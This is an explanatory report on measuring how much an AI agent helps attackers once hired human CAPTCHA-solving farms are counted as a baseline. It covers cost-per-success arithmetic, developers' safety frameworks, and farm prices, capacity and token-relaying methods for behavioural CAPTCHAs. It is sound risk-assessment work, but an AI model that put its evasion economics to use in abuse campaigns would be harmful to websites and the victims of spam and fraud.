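# Measuring the marginal uplift of AI agents when cheap human substitutes already exist

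## What marginal uplift is and why hired humans matter to it

Marginal uplift is the increase in what someone can do, or the fall in what it costs them, when they add an AI agent to what they already use. People who assess AI misuse need the concept because much of the activity they are concerned about predates AI. Spammers and fraudsters can already hire people, often very cheaply, to open accounts, message strangers or pass website checks. An agent that does the same work helps them only to the extent that it is cheaper, faster or more reliable than those people, or can do more of the work.

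An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. While a chatbot can explain how to fill in a registration form, an agent opens the page, fills in the form, reads the error message and tries again. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) define the term similarly, and both definitions include "little to no human oversight". This makes hired labour a natural comparison, since a contractor also takes a job and returns a result without the client watching every step.

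### Having a capability and adding one

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something harmful, and how well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects: cyberattack, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomous action. Developers increasingly rely on outsiders to run these tests before a release, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The result is often a score. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), for example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 security challenges.

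A score of that kind describes the model but doesn't measure how much it would help an attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this complaint about their own field, saying that evaluations often lack the context to show how AI might change the cost of carrying out an attack. To check whether an agent makes X easier or cheaper, and not just whether it can do X, we need to know how people did X before and what they paid.

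Uplift studies usually have one group of people attempt a task with the model and another attempt it without. The difference between their results is the uplift. Organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks, RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used it for differences between successive model versions. The paper avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement, and access to a model may leave people no better at a task, or worse. The same caution applies to prices, since an agent's marginal uplift can be nil and a fair measurement has to allow for that.

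Marginal uplift depends a good deal on what the "without" side of the comparison includes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes one that sets its danger threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and criticises the policy for not specifying how much uplift is material. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the increase beyond the risk that existing models or other technologies already pose. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) likewise compared models that anyone can download with "pre-existing technologies", and judged that there was too little research at the time to determine the marginal risk. These baselines cover research, tools and technologies but not hired people, who are the attacker's main alternative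 for some tasks.

An invented example shows why leaving out hired humans matters. Suppose hired people complete an abusive task for $2 per thousand, and an agent does it equally well for $1 per thousand. Each month, an attacker buys a million completions, causing victims to lose $50,000.

The marginal uplift is a saving of $1 per thousand completions, which cuts the attacker's monthly bill from $2,000 to $1,000. Absolute risk is the total expected harm, with no baseline subtracted. It is $50,000 a month if the attacker switches to the agent and changes nothing else. Marginal risk is the difference in expected harm between a world with the agent and a stated baseline, here the world where the attacker hires people. The victims lose $50,000 in both worlds, so the marginal risk is zero. But if the attacker instead spends the full $2,000 on two million completions and the harm grows in proportion,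 losses reach $100,000 and the marginal risk is $50,000.

The uplift is $1 per thousand in both versions of the story. Whether it leads to harm depends on what the attacker does with the saving, and no test of the agent alone can show that. An assessor who forgot about the hired people would attribute all the harm to the agent, including the $50,000 that the victims were losing anyway.

### CAPTCHAs and the people who solve them

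The task with the best-documented price for human labor is solving CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from programs. In the classic form, the visitor types out distorted letters shown in a picture. Websites put these tests in front of account registration and comment forms to stop programs from signing up or posting thousands of times. A good CAPTCHA is easy for people to solve, hard for computers to solve, and easy for a computer to generate and mark.

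Hired labour gets round this design completely, because the test only checks whether a human is present and the attacker can hire one. The attacker's program forwards each CAPTCHA it meets to a solving farm, a service that passes CAPTCHAs to paid human workers and returns their answers, and then carries on. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) traced paid solving back to an advertisement from 2006. Farms have since stayed in business through several generations of the test. According to *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), they now also handle CAPTCHAs based on how a visitor behaves, at a steady $1 to $4 per thousand.

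The trade also offers an early case of a machine capability that added little. By 2009 programs could read some CAPTCHAs. Motoyama and colleagues bought a commercial forum-spamming package whose built-in solvers were right every time on nearly all the types they covered, usually within a second. But those types were mostly weak, and sites kept changing their tests to defeat the solvers. In August 2009 the package's author added a connection to human solving services, which Motoyama and colleagues read as a sign that software alone no longer satisfied the customers. They argued that a software solver has to earn back its price before the site changes the test, and that it also has to cost less than people doing the same job. An AI agent faces the second condition too, but it may avoid the first if it can cope with a new test without a programmer's help. That possibility is a large part of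 why agents are worth measuring afresh.

### Price, success rate, delay and throughput

Comparing an agent with a farm takes four quantities. Price is what the buyer pays for an attempt. Success rate is the share of attempts that give a usable result. Delay is the time from request to answer. Throughput is the number of usable results in a given time, and it can be high even when delay is long, because many workers can answer at once. A worker who needs ten seconds per answer supplies at most 360 an hour, while a hundred such workers supply up to 36,000.

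A program can trade some accuracy for speed. One that Motoyama and colleagues tested on a popular CAPTCHA took 105 seconds per answer and was right 30% of the time on the older of two sets. With fewer internal repetitions, it took 12 seconds, about as long as a person, and was right 29% of the time. Even at that speed, it was much less accurate than people, who got 75% to 90% of the same tests right.

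Price and success rate combine into a single figure:

cost per success = price per attempt / success rate

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, a buyer pays for 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success. The expected cost of a success is therefore the cost of one attempt divided by *p*. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to compare language models with one another and with human experts.

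Differences in success rate can reverse a ranking based on price per attempt. Suppose a thousand attempts cost $2 with hired people and $1 with an agent, and that people succeed 90% of the time and the agent 40%. A thousand successes then cost $2.22 with people and $2.50 with the agent. Because its attempts cost half as much, the agent would be cheaper per success only if it succeeded more than half as often as people, or more than 45% of the time.

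The formula holds when the buyer pays for failed attempts and can try again. If a seller charges only for correct answers, the price is already a cost per success, and dividing it by the success rate would count the failures twice. Retries may also be limited. Motoyama and colleagues report that in 2010 many forums blocked an IP address after five to seven failures. The program above, which was right 18% of the time on the newer set, would have a 37% chance of failing five times in a row, compared with about 0.1% for a person who is right 75% of the time.

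A success rate also doesn't show whether repeated attempts at the same task are independent. An agent with a 50% success rate may solve every task half the time, or it may always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest. An attacker who can swap a hard task for a new one pays the same on average in either case. But if the attacker needs one particular task done, the second kind of agent may never do it, no matter how much the attacker spends.

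The simple ratio leaves out some costs. Erol and colleagues mention checking the output, waiting for it and paying for the consequences of errors. If checking costs *k* per attempt and each failure does further damage worth *L*, the cost per success becomes (price + *k* + (1 − *p*)*L*) / *p*. Leaving out *k* can give absurd results. Erol and colleagues told a small model to guess at random on multiple-choice science questions, and by the simple ratio it beat every serious model, at a tiny fraction of a cent per correct answer, because the ratio excludes the cost of working out which guesses were right. CAPTCHAs largely avoid this problem because the website marks each answer immediately, at no charge.

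The same paper gives a way to express uplift in money. Uplift is the lowest cost per success among the options that existed before the new model, including people, minus the lowest cost once the model is added. If people cost $2 per thousand successes and an agent costs $1, the uplift is $1 per thousand. If the agent costs $3, the uplift is zero, however impressive the agent is, because a buyer who cares only about cost will keep hiring people. The result therefore depends on which earlier options are included.

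### Dearer, about as cheap, or much cheaper

If an agent costs more than hired people, an attacker who can hire them has no financial reason to switch. *COGNITION* (2025), which tested image-reading language models as CAPTCHA solvers, found that a success cost under 10 cents on easy types and roughly 10 to 100 times as much on six hard types. Farms of human solvers charge a fraction of a cent. The absolute risk from automated abuse remains, but the agent adds little to it, except perhaps when used by someone who cannot or will not deal with a farm.

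The result also goes out of date, so a finding that an agent is too expensive should include the date of the measurement. Erol and colleagues found that between May 2024 and February 2025 the lowest cost of a correct answer halved about every 2.6 months on one set of competition mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on another. An agent that costs ten times as much as hired people would match their price in roughly nine months at the faster rate and two years at the slower, though these rates may not hold for CAPTCHAs.

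If the agent costs about the same as people, it is a substitute, an input that replaces another. The attacker spends about as much as before, so the change in cost adds little harm. Any uplift then depends on delay and throughput. A farm can run short of workers at a busy hour, and an agent that matches its price but can run in ten thousand copies at once may allow an attack that the farm could not supply. The copies need their own computing power and accounts, though, so the number an attacker can run has to be measured.

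Much cheaper or more plentiful agents deserve the most worry. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that stages of an attack that used to demand money, time or skill will require far less of them. They separate capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. A large enough fall in price can produce both, because it lets existing attackers do more and lets others afford to start.

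Legitimate work gives an idea of how much cheaper agents can be than hired people. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks from a range of occupations. People charged $24.79 per task on average, while agents running on two models, now well behind the best, cost $0.94 and $2.39 and took about 88% less time. These are prices per task, not per success, and the agents' work was not yet reliably good enough to replace the people's. Even so, if the people always succeeded and checking were free, the more expensive agent would need to succeed only about one time in ten to match their cost per success. But checking is seldom free for work of this kind. If each check cost a hypothetical $5, that agent would cost about $74 per success at the same success rate, three times the human price.

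The price of human labor also limits how much money an agent can save an attacker. The saving could be large where people charge $24.79, but where they charge $2 per thousand, even a free agent would save only $2 per thousand. Any large increase in harm would then have to come from greater quantity or speed, or from attackers for whom even that price was too high.

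## Choosing what the agent is compared with

An established spam business can easily pay $2 per thousand, but a teenager with no way to pay a foreign service can't. The same agent may therefore help the teenager a great deal and the business not at all. Before testing the agent, an evaluator has to decide who the attacker is, what they are trying to do, and what other means they have.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of a malicious use into three stages. Evaluators first check whether an AI system can do the task at all, which a single success may be enough to show. They then measure how well and how cheaply the system does the task, and how much it improves on other methods, "including human baselines". Finally, investigators look for people who are using the system this way.

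The task needs a narrow description. "Opening accounts" could mean opening accounts that last an hour or ones that survive a website's checks for a month, and hired people may charge very different prices for the two. Kapoor and colleagues criticize researchers writing about AI and cybersecurity for often lumping together threats that need separate analyses, such as finding software flaws and writing malware. They also want the attacker's resources stated, since a lone hacker works differently from a government-backed group.

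### One agent against four baselines

A baseline is the stated set of tools, services and people that the evaluator compares the agent with. The usual baselines are the attacker working without AI, ordinary software such as a script, AI models that are already available, and hired people. The choice of baseline can greatly change the result.

Suppose an agent opens forum accounts for $6 per thousand. An attacker working by hand needs 30 seconds per account and values an hour of work at $12, so a thousand accounts cost $100. A script costs only 50 cents per thousand attempts but succeeds 5% of the time, so a thousand accounts cost $10. An older AI agent opens a thousand accounts for $8, and hired people do it for $3.

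| The attacker's other means | Cost per thousand accounts | Saving from the $6 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own labour | $100 | $94 |
| Ordinary software | $10 | $4 |
| Existing AI agent | $8 | $2 |
| Hired people | $3 | None |

From this one test, someone could truthfully report that the agent cuts an attacker's costs by 94% or that it saves the attacker nothing, depending on the baseline. The attacker's own labour is the right baseline for someone who works alone without tools or contacts. Comparing the agent with ordinary software shows whether it improves on the automation that spammers already had, and comparing it with the older agent shows whether releasing this particular model makes a difference. Comparing it with the price of hired people shows whether an attacker who already buys labour has a reason to switch.

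Uplift is measured against the cheapest means available, so it is zero for an attacker who has all four. An attacker who can't hire anyone can still use software or AI. The cheapest remaining option is then the older agent at $8, so the uplift is $2, not $94.

Evaluators also sort baselines by whether they include AI. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the models already available and so changes with each release. A human-service baseline includes people whom the attacker can hire at market price. These categories overlap because solving farms operated long before modern AI agents, so a pre-AI baseline that covers everything an attacker could buy in, say, 2021 includes them. In an experiment, however, "no AI" often means one volunteer with a web browser. An evaluator could call either of these the "no AI" baseline, but in the forum example the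 agent saves $94 compared with the lone volunteer and nothing compared with the full pre-AI market.

### The six steps of Kapoor and Bommasani

Much of the current discussion of marginal risk goes back to a dispute about open foundation models, general-purpose AI models that anyone can download and run. Once such a model is published, its developer can't recall the copies and usually can't see how people use them. A policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others proposed judging these models against closed models or existing technologies, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues then turned that advice into six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, which work equally well for an agent.

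1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, explains how someone would carry it out, and describes the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning the harm that people already do without the new model. In the case of CAPTCHAs, the solving farms belong here.
3. Describe the existing defences and how well they work. They may be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like penalties for distributing abusive images.
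4. Present evidence of the marginal risk. The assessor looks for harm that goes beyond the existing risk and that the existing defences would not stop.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Defenders can change their methods, sometimes with the help of the same AI models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly the cost of running a model will fall.

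The fourth step depends on the two before it. If a model only repeats what an encyclopedia contains, the risk from that information is already part of the existing risk. If email filters catch phishing messages whoever wrote them, a machine that writes more of them may achieve little. Defences can also fail because of quantity alone. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child abuse images, which could overwhelm the police even though the law against them is clear. For an agent that solves CAPTCHAs, an evaluator might find at the third step that a site also requires a phone number for each account, in which case cheaper solving may produce no extra accounts.

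They worked through two cases themselves. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, because attackers and defenders had used automated search tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but a model adapted to depict a particular person let non-experts make them, and defences were weak.

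In the second case, "marginal risk" means the added risk compared with closed models and older technology, whatever its size. The researchers have had to explain this because some readers thought "marginal" meant small.

The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested partly on the fact that no attackers were known to have succeeded with open models. It can't be relied on for the strongest models of 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra is a closed model, so this doesn't directly contradict the 2024 finding about open models, but an assessor would now have to redo the analysis.

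Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The researchers had typically described the threat well but left out the comparison. Hazell's 2023 study of language models that write personalised phishing emails did not analyse whether the emails would get past the protections in email services, or what follows if such text is already cheap to produce without AI. Gopal and colleagues' 2023 study of biological weapons did not compare the help a model gave with the information available on the open internet.

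Musser's 2023 study of propaganda came closer to this report's method, because it estimated how much a model saves on writing. But it left out the cost of distribution, such as maintaining fake profiles and avoiding moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to exceed the cost of writing. They argue that none of the incomplete studies can show by itself that open models have increased the risk to society, though they don't call any of these studies wrong.

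Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of. They also acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle whether to release a model. Hired people fit only under its "other relevant reference points", so an assessor has to think of adding them.

### What AI developers compare their models with

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections it would then need. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, listed twelve developers with such a framework. Most thresholds in these frameworks involve a comparison, since "significant help" has to mean more help than the attacker could otherwise get.

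The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but still applied it to Astra in September. OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and a California law. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from July.

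| Document | Baseline for misuse | Date of the baseline | Do hired people count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Existing "tools", or "tools and resources", without frontier AI | 2021 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Public information and search engines; for novices making weapons, existing tools | 2021 for novices, otherwise none | Not stated, though talking to experts serves as a measure of good advice |
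| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | For new chemical or biological weapons, having to recruit a rare specialist | AI models of 2023, given as an example | Yes, for that threshold |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | A world without generative AI | None | Not stated |

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about with the tools and resources of, for example, 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". It is unclear whether "resources" includes people for hire. If it does, solving CAPTCHAs for what a CAPTCHA farm charges is not net new, but solving them for a tenth of that price could be.

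Such an agent would still fail the severity criterion, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and spam causes far less harm than that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to the whole design because it excludes any danger that fails even one criterion. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but most commercial abuse would not reach that either. An evaluator of everyday abuse can therefore use the developers' way of defining a baseline, but not their harm thresholds.

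For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Tools, in the ordinary sense, don't include people. One of OpenAI's examples of a model that crosses the threshold is a model that gives advice similar to what a person would get by talking directly to experts, but OpenAI doesn't list expert help among the things the novice already has. Assuming the novice has no human help may be reasonable for weapons, since few experts would take the job. It would be a poor assumption for CAPTCHAs, because anyone with a small budget can pay people to solve them.

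OpenAI's threshold in cybersecurity is the removal of "existing bottlenecks" to attacks on a larger scale. OpenAI does not say what those bottlenecks are or what date "existing" refers to. If an attacker can easily hire more workers, automating their work removes no bottleneck, even if the agent does the work well.

Anthropic comes closest to a human-service baseline. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic suggests that these specialists number in the hundreds, and it assumes that the team has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. The baseline therefore already includes hired experts, and the danger is that AI could replace the specialists whom the team may be unable to hire even with that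 money. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold to this wording in May to match the threat more closely.

The baseline changes elsewhere in the same policy. For known chemical and biological weapons, the threshold is significant help to people with a basic technical education, but Anthropic doesn't say what alternative "significant" is judged against. The company uses "marginal risk" to mean the risk its models add given the risks that other AI systems already pose, which is a different baseline from the 2023 one.

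Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds by "additional" expected harm, which a footnote explains is relative to "a baseline without generative AI". Read literally, that baseline includes everyone an attacker could hire, since they would be available without generative AI, but Google DeepMind never mentions them. It considers other companies' models only later, when judging whether the risk left after its safeguards is acceptable, so a model doesn't seem less capable merely because a rival has released a similar one. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a summary by the research organisation GovAI, some developers now also allow themselves to relax safeguards when a rival's are weaker.

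All three companies measure AI against human labour when the labour is their own. One of OpenAI's thresholds is a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". Google DeepMind has a similar test for any of its teams working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. None of the three documents sets out a similar price comparison for the labour that attackers buy. A company knows its own payroll much better than a criminal's, but the price of solving CAPTCHAs is public, so the companies have less reason to leave the comparison out for that task.

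### Whether hired people belong in the baseline

The reason to include hired people is that attackers do hire them, as the long survival of the solving farms shows. Governments also employ people for abusive work. According to Kapoor and colleagues' summary, Musser's study gives examples of the Chinese government and Russian agencies producing propaganda in bulk without the new models.

However, an attacker may be unable to find, pay or trust the workers. Finding them can take contacts or a shared language. The attacker may also have no suitable account to pay from, or fear that a payment will leave a trace. Trust is a bigger problem, because a worker may cheat or blackmail the client, or go to the police. How much these obstacles matter depends mostly on the task. Someone who types the letters from a CAPTCHA learns almost nothing about the client, but someone hired to break into a company's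 network has to know which company it is.

An evaluator can include the risk of exposure in a contractor's cost. If a contractor charges $2,000 for a break-in and has a 5% chance of exposing the client, who would then lose $100,000, the expected loss is $5,000 and the contractor's total expected cost is $7,000. An agent that costs $3,000 is more expensive than the contractor's fee alone, but may be much cheaper once the evaluator counts exposure.

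The agent's cost should also include the risk of exposure. A company that sells access to a model may monitor its users and close accounts. If there is a 1% chance that this exposes the attacker, the agent costs $4,000. An open model running on the attacker's own computer avoids that risk because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, its developer normally can't observe how people use it. Two equally capable agents can therefore give the same attacker different amounts of uplift.

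Comparing an agent with a human service can also make the agent look too harmless. The advertised price may hold for ten thousand jobs a day but not for ten million, so hired people may be an alternative only at the smaller volume. Workers may also use AI themselves. A farm whose staff give the easy tests to a model still looks like a human service to its customers, but its price may already reflect the kind of agent the evaluator wants to judge.

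For routine work with public prices, such as solving CAPTCHAs, these objections don't justify leaving hired people out of the comparison, because the market is open, the worker learns little, and the price is a good estimate of what the attacker pays. For work that requires rare skill or reveals the crime, an advertised price is much weaker evidence that a given attacker could get the job done. The evaluator should then report one result for attackers who can hire and another for those who can't. In the forum example, the result was zero for the first group and $2 per thousand accounts for the second. An average would hide that the agent helps only one group, and the evaluator seldom knows how large each group is. Goldstein and Sastry warn that attackers' skills, resources and intentions are hard to establish, and that people who misuse AI try to keep it secret.

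### What to write down before the test

The agent in the forum example saved $94 or nothing depending on the baseline, so an evaluator who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion. It is safer to put the choice in writing first. For the forum example, the record might contain the following:

- The attacker is a spam business that spends $5,000 a month, can write simple scripts and already has an account with a solving farm.
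- The task is to open forum accounts. An account counts as a success only if it still works after seven days.
- The other means are the attacker's own labour, scripts, existing AI agents and hired people. The record gives the price, success rate, delay and capacity of each, and a reason for anything the evaluator leaves out.
- All prices and AI models are those available on a stated day.
- The forum's CAPTCHAs, phone checks and limits on repeated attempts stay switched on, and the agent and the hired people face the same ones.
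- The hired workers see only the CAPTCHA, while the company that provides the agent can see the whole job and may close the account.
- A saving of half the cost per account, or twice as many accounts per day, would count as material uplift. Smaller differences would not.
- The shakiest assumption is that the farm could double its output without raising its price. If it couldn't, the evaluator would have to recalculate the result for large orders.

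## Measuring the price and capacity of human CAPTCHA solving

An evaluator can use existing research to estimate whether a solving farm could double its output without raising its price. In 2009 and 2010, Motoyama and colleagues bought from farms, flooded them with requests and signed up as workers. Others have since updated parts of their work, but it remains the fullest account of the market.

### Five months as a customer

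The researchers chose eight widely advertised services that charged from $1 to $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. They collected about 7,500 CAPTCHAs each from 25 popular websites and from reCaptcha, a provider whose tests many sites used. Every five minutes for about five months, they sent the same CAPTCHA to all the services at once and recorded when each answer came back. The services they used most received more than 28,000 requests each. Two of the eight closed before the study ended, which the researchers attributed to cheaper competitors.

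The researchers had no answer key, so they made one by vote. The most common answer among the services counted as correct, and in a tie every answer counted as wrong. When they checked 1,025 of the CAPTCHAs by eye, they found the vote unreliable in just over 8% of cases. A difference of two or three points between a farm and an agent means little when both are marked against a key like that.

At seven of the services, 86% to 89% of answers were correct, and at the eighth, about 80% were. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three quarters arrived within 20 seconds, which was fast enough for most websites. Price was a poor guide to speed. Median times were 9.4 seconds for the $20 service and 9.6 seconds for Antigate, which advertised a price of $1. However, the researchers had offered Antigate up to $2 to get their requests accepted. The slowest service took 21.3 seconds and charged $6.60.

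The workers' accuracy depended heavily on the CAPTCHA. Their median error rate was about 5% on PayPal's CAPTCHAs and 57% on those of Youku, a Chinese video site, perhaps because they rarely saw Youku's. Evaluators therefore have to measure a farm's success rate on the same CAPTCHA that the agent will face.

These error rates also leave out requests that a service refused. One service that charged $1 answered only about 80% of requests, so roughly 70% of what the researchers sent it came back correct. At Antigate, about 86% did. The customer may not be charged for a refusal, but an attacker's program still has to try again, often with a new CAPTCHA.

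### The price of an answer that arrives in time

A correct answer is useless if it arrives after the website's time limit. Motoyama and colleagues therefore counted late answers as failures when calculating the cost per success, which they called the adjusted price.

In one example, a customer needs answers within 30 seconds, the service charges $2 per thousand answers, and 70% of its answers are correct and arrive in time. The adjusted price is $2 / 0.70 = $2.86 per thousand useful answers.

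Just before this example, however, they say that customers don't have to pay for wrong answers. If so, $2.86 is too high, unless every useless answer was correct but late. Suppose that of a thousand answers, 700 are useful, 180 are correct but late, and 120 are wrong. A customer who gets refunds for the wrong ones pays for 880 answers, which comes to $1.76, or $2.51 per thousand useful answers. An evaluator who wants a single figure needs to know the refund rule and how many of the useless answers were wrong rather than late.

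The deadline can also change which service is better value. When the customer could wait more than 25 seconds, the two $1 services offered the best value and the $20 service the worst. When the answer had to arrive within 8 seconds, the $20 service was better value than a $2 service that was rarely that fast. Likewise, an agent that takes a minute per CAPTCHA can't replace a human solving service on a site that allows 30 seconds, whatever each attempt costs.

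### How much work a farm can take at once

One request every five minutes is too few to measure capacity, so Motoyama and colleagues also sent bursts of CAPTCHAs to five of the services, raising the rate in steps until a service seemed overloaded. Two services levelled off at 14 to 15 answers a second, one at eight and another at four. Antigate, the largest, returned 27 to 41 a second and still refused very few requests when 1,536 programs were submitting CAPTCHAs at once. The researchers stopped there because of the expense.

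The rate gives a rough count of the people at work:

busy workers = answers per second × seconds of work per answer

The owner of another service, whom the paper calls Mr. E, told the researchers that his workers took 10 to 12 seconds per CAPTCHA, and the researchers used a range of 10 to 13. At 41 answers a second, that means 410 to 533 workers, which they reported as at least 400 to 500. The estimate depends on the fastest rate they saw; 27 answers a second would require only 270 to 351 workers. But it is a minimum, because Antigate had not reached its limit and some of its workers were presumably busy with other customers. Two years later, Krebs on Security (2012) reported Antigate's claim that 500 to 1,000 workers were usually online.

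A farm's burst rate is a poor guide to its daily capacity. At 41 a second, Antigate alone would solve 3.5 million CAPTCHAs a day, but Motoyama and colleagues estimated the whole industry's capacity at around a million. The number of available workers also changes by the hour. In *How Secure is Your Website?*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023) recorded one service's published worker counts and found far fewer people online between 18:00 and midnight UTC, when much of South-East Asia is asleep. Demand peaked during the same hours.

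Antigate and another service, DeCaptcher, let customers bid above the list price to go first when the service is busy. Late one afternoon in California, Motoyama and colleagues offered DeCaptcher its standard $2 per thousand answers and got eight answers a second. A few minutes later they offered $5 and got 18. DeCaptcher charged the full bid on every answer, so the cost rose from 1.6 cents a second to 9 cents. The extra ten answers a second cost 7.4 cents, or $7.40 per thousand, nearly four times the list price. They don't regard this one trial as conclusive. At Antigate, bidding $1 over the base price improved the service, but bidding more than that made no noticeable difference.

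The DeCaptcher result is evidence against assuming that a farm could double its output at the same price. An agent that costs $4 per thousand answers saves nothing for a customer who can get enough answers at $2, but for one who needs those ten extra answers a second at a busy hour, it would cost little more than half as much as outbidding other customers.

The higher bid probably didn't bring in more workers, either. The researchers saw no matching rise in workers' pay and concluded that the service kept the extra money. If a bid only moves one customer's requests up the queue, other customers' requests wait longer or fail, and total abuse may hardly change. Copies of an agent would add to that total, so the agent could have a larger effect on harm than on any one customer's bill.

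### What the workers earned

To study the market from the workers' side, Motoyama and colleagues joined the websites where workers for Antigate and DeCaptcher received their tasks. They didn't want to solve CAPTCHAs for spammers, so they paid the same service to solve each one and passed on the answer. This left the solving to the people who would have done it anyway.

Antigate's workers earned 50 to 75 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, while its customers paid about $1 to $2. DeCaptcher's workers earned $1, and its customers paid at least $2. Mr. E said that half his revenue was profit, about a tenth went to servers and bandwidth, and the rest went to workers and commissions for business partners. With margins like these, a farm could cut its prices if it began losing customers to an AI agent. The agent might then save its users less than it would at today's list price, even if the agent itself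 had not changed.

Pay had already fallen a long way. Job advertisements from 2007 routinely offered as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs. The typical offer fell to $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and 75 cents by 2010, when some workers earned as little as 50 cents. The work needs little skill and can go to anyone with an internet connection, so recruiters turned from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. One site told its workers that it was getting too few CAPTCHAs because its rivals charged less, and soon lowered its rate from $1 to 75 cents.

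Even the most productive workers earned little. Antigate's worker site listed its top 100 earners, whose average pay fell from $106 a month at the start of December 2009 to $47 after a cut in bonuses. Krebs on Security calculated that someone who solved six CAPTCHAs a minute for eight hours would make about $1 to $2.88 a day.

The researchers also used CAPTCHAs to locate the workers. Some showed numbers written as words in one of 21 languages and asked for the digits, and others asked for the current time. Workers at most services did well in Chinese, and 78% of the usable answers about the time matched China's time zone. On freelance forums, people looking for CAPTCHA work greatly outnumbered the jobs on offer. A farm short of workers one evening could therefore probably hire more within weeks, which would help an attacker planning a long campaign but not one who needs answers that night.

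Human workers could also learn new tests. In December 2009 Microsoft began to use a CAPTCHA that asked people to pick out the cats from pictures of cats and dogs. Within five weeks DeCaptcher was offering to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. It got 46.5% right, with a median time of 39 seconds. If customers paid for wrong answers, a thousand correct ones cost $8.60, about four times as much as before. The new test raised the cost, at least for a time, but didn't drive the farms out. Writing software for each new test made less financial sense for a farm, since the researchers estimated that a $10,000 program would need over 65 million uses to become cheaper than hired labour.

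### CAPTCHAs that judge behaviour

Farms faced a larger change from 2013 onwards, when Google and then other providers began to judge how visitors behaved as well as what they answered. In these behavioural CAPTCHAs, a script on the page records data such as mouse movements and browser details. If the visitor passes, the provider issues a token, a short-lived code that the website checks before it accepts the visitor's form. Some versions show no puzzle. A worker who receives only a picture and sends back a few letters can't pass these tests.

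The farms got round this by having workers take the whole test. In *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues describe how a worker's software now presents the CAPTCHA as if the worker were visiting the target website, and how the farm passes the resulting token to the client. The farms also help the client and the worker look like one visitor. The farms that Nguyen and colleagues found charged about $1 to $4 per thousand CAPTCHAs, similar to the $2 common for typed letters in 2010.

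The price has stayed much the same since 2010, but each CAPTCHA takes longer to solve. Jin and colleagues tested five services for a day in 2023 and considered 20 to 40 seconds normal for a CAPTCHA with images. Five hundred people can supply about 42 answers a second if each answer takes 12 seconds, but only about 17 if it takes 30. The 2010 burst rates would therefore overstate how quickly a farm with the same number of workers could solve newer CAPTCHAs.

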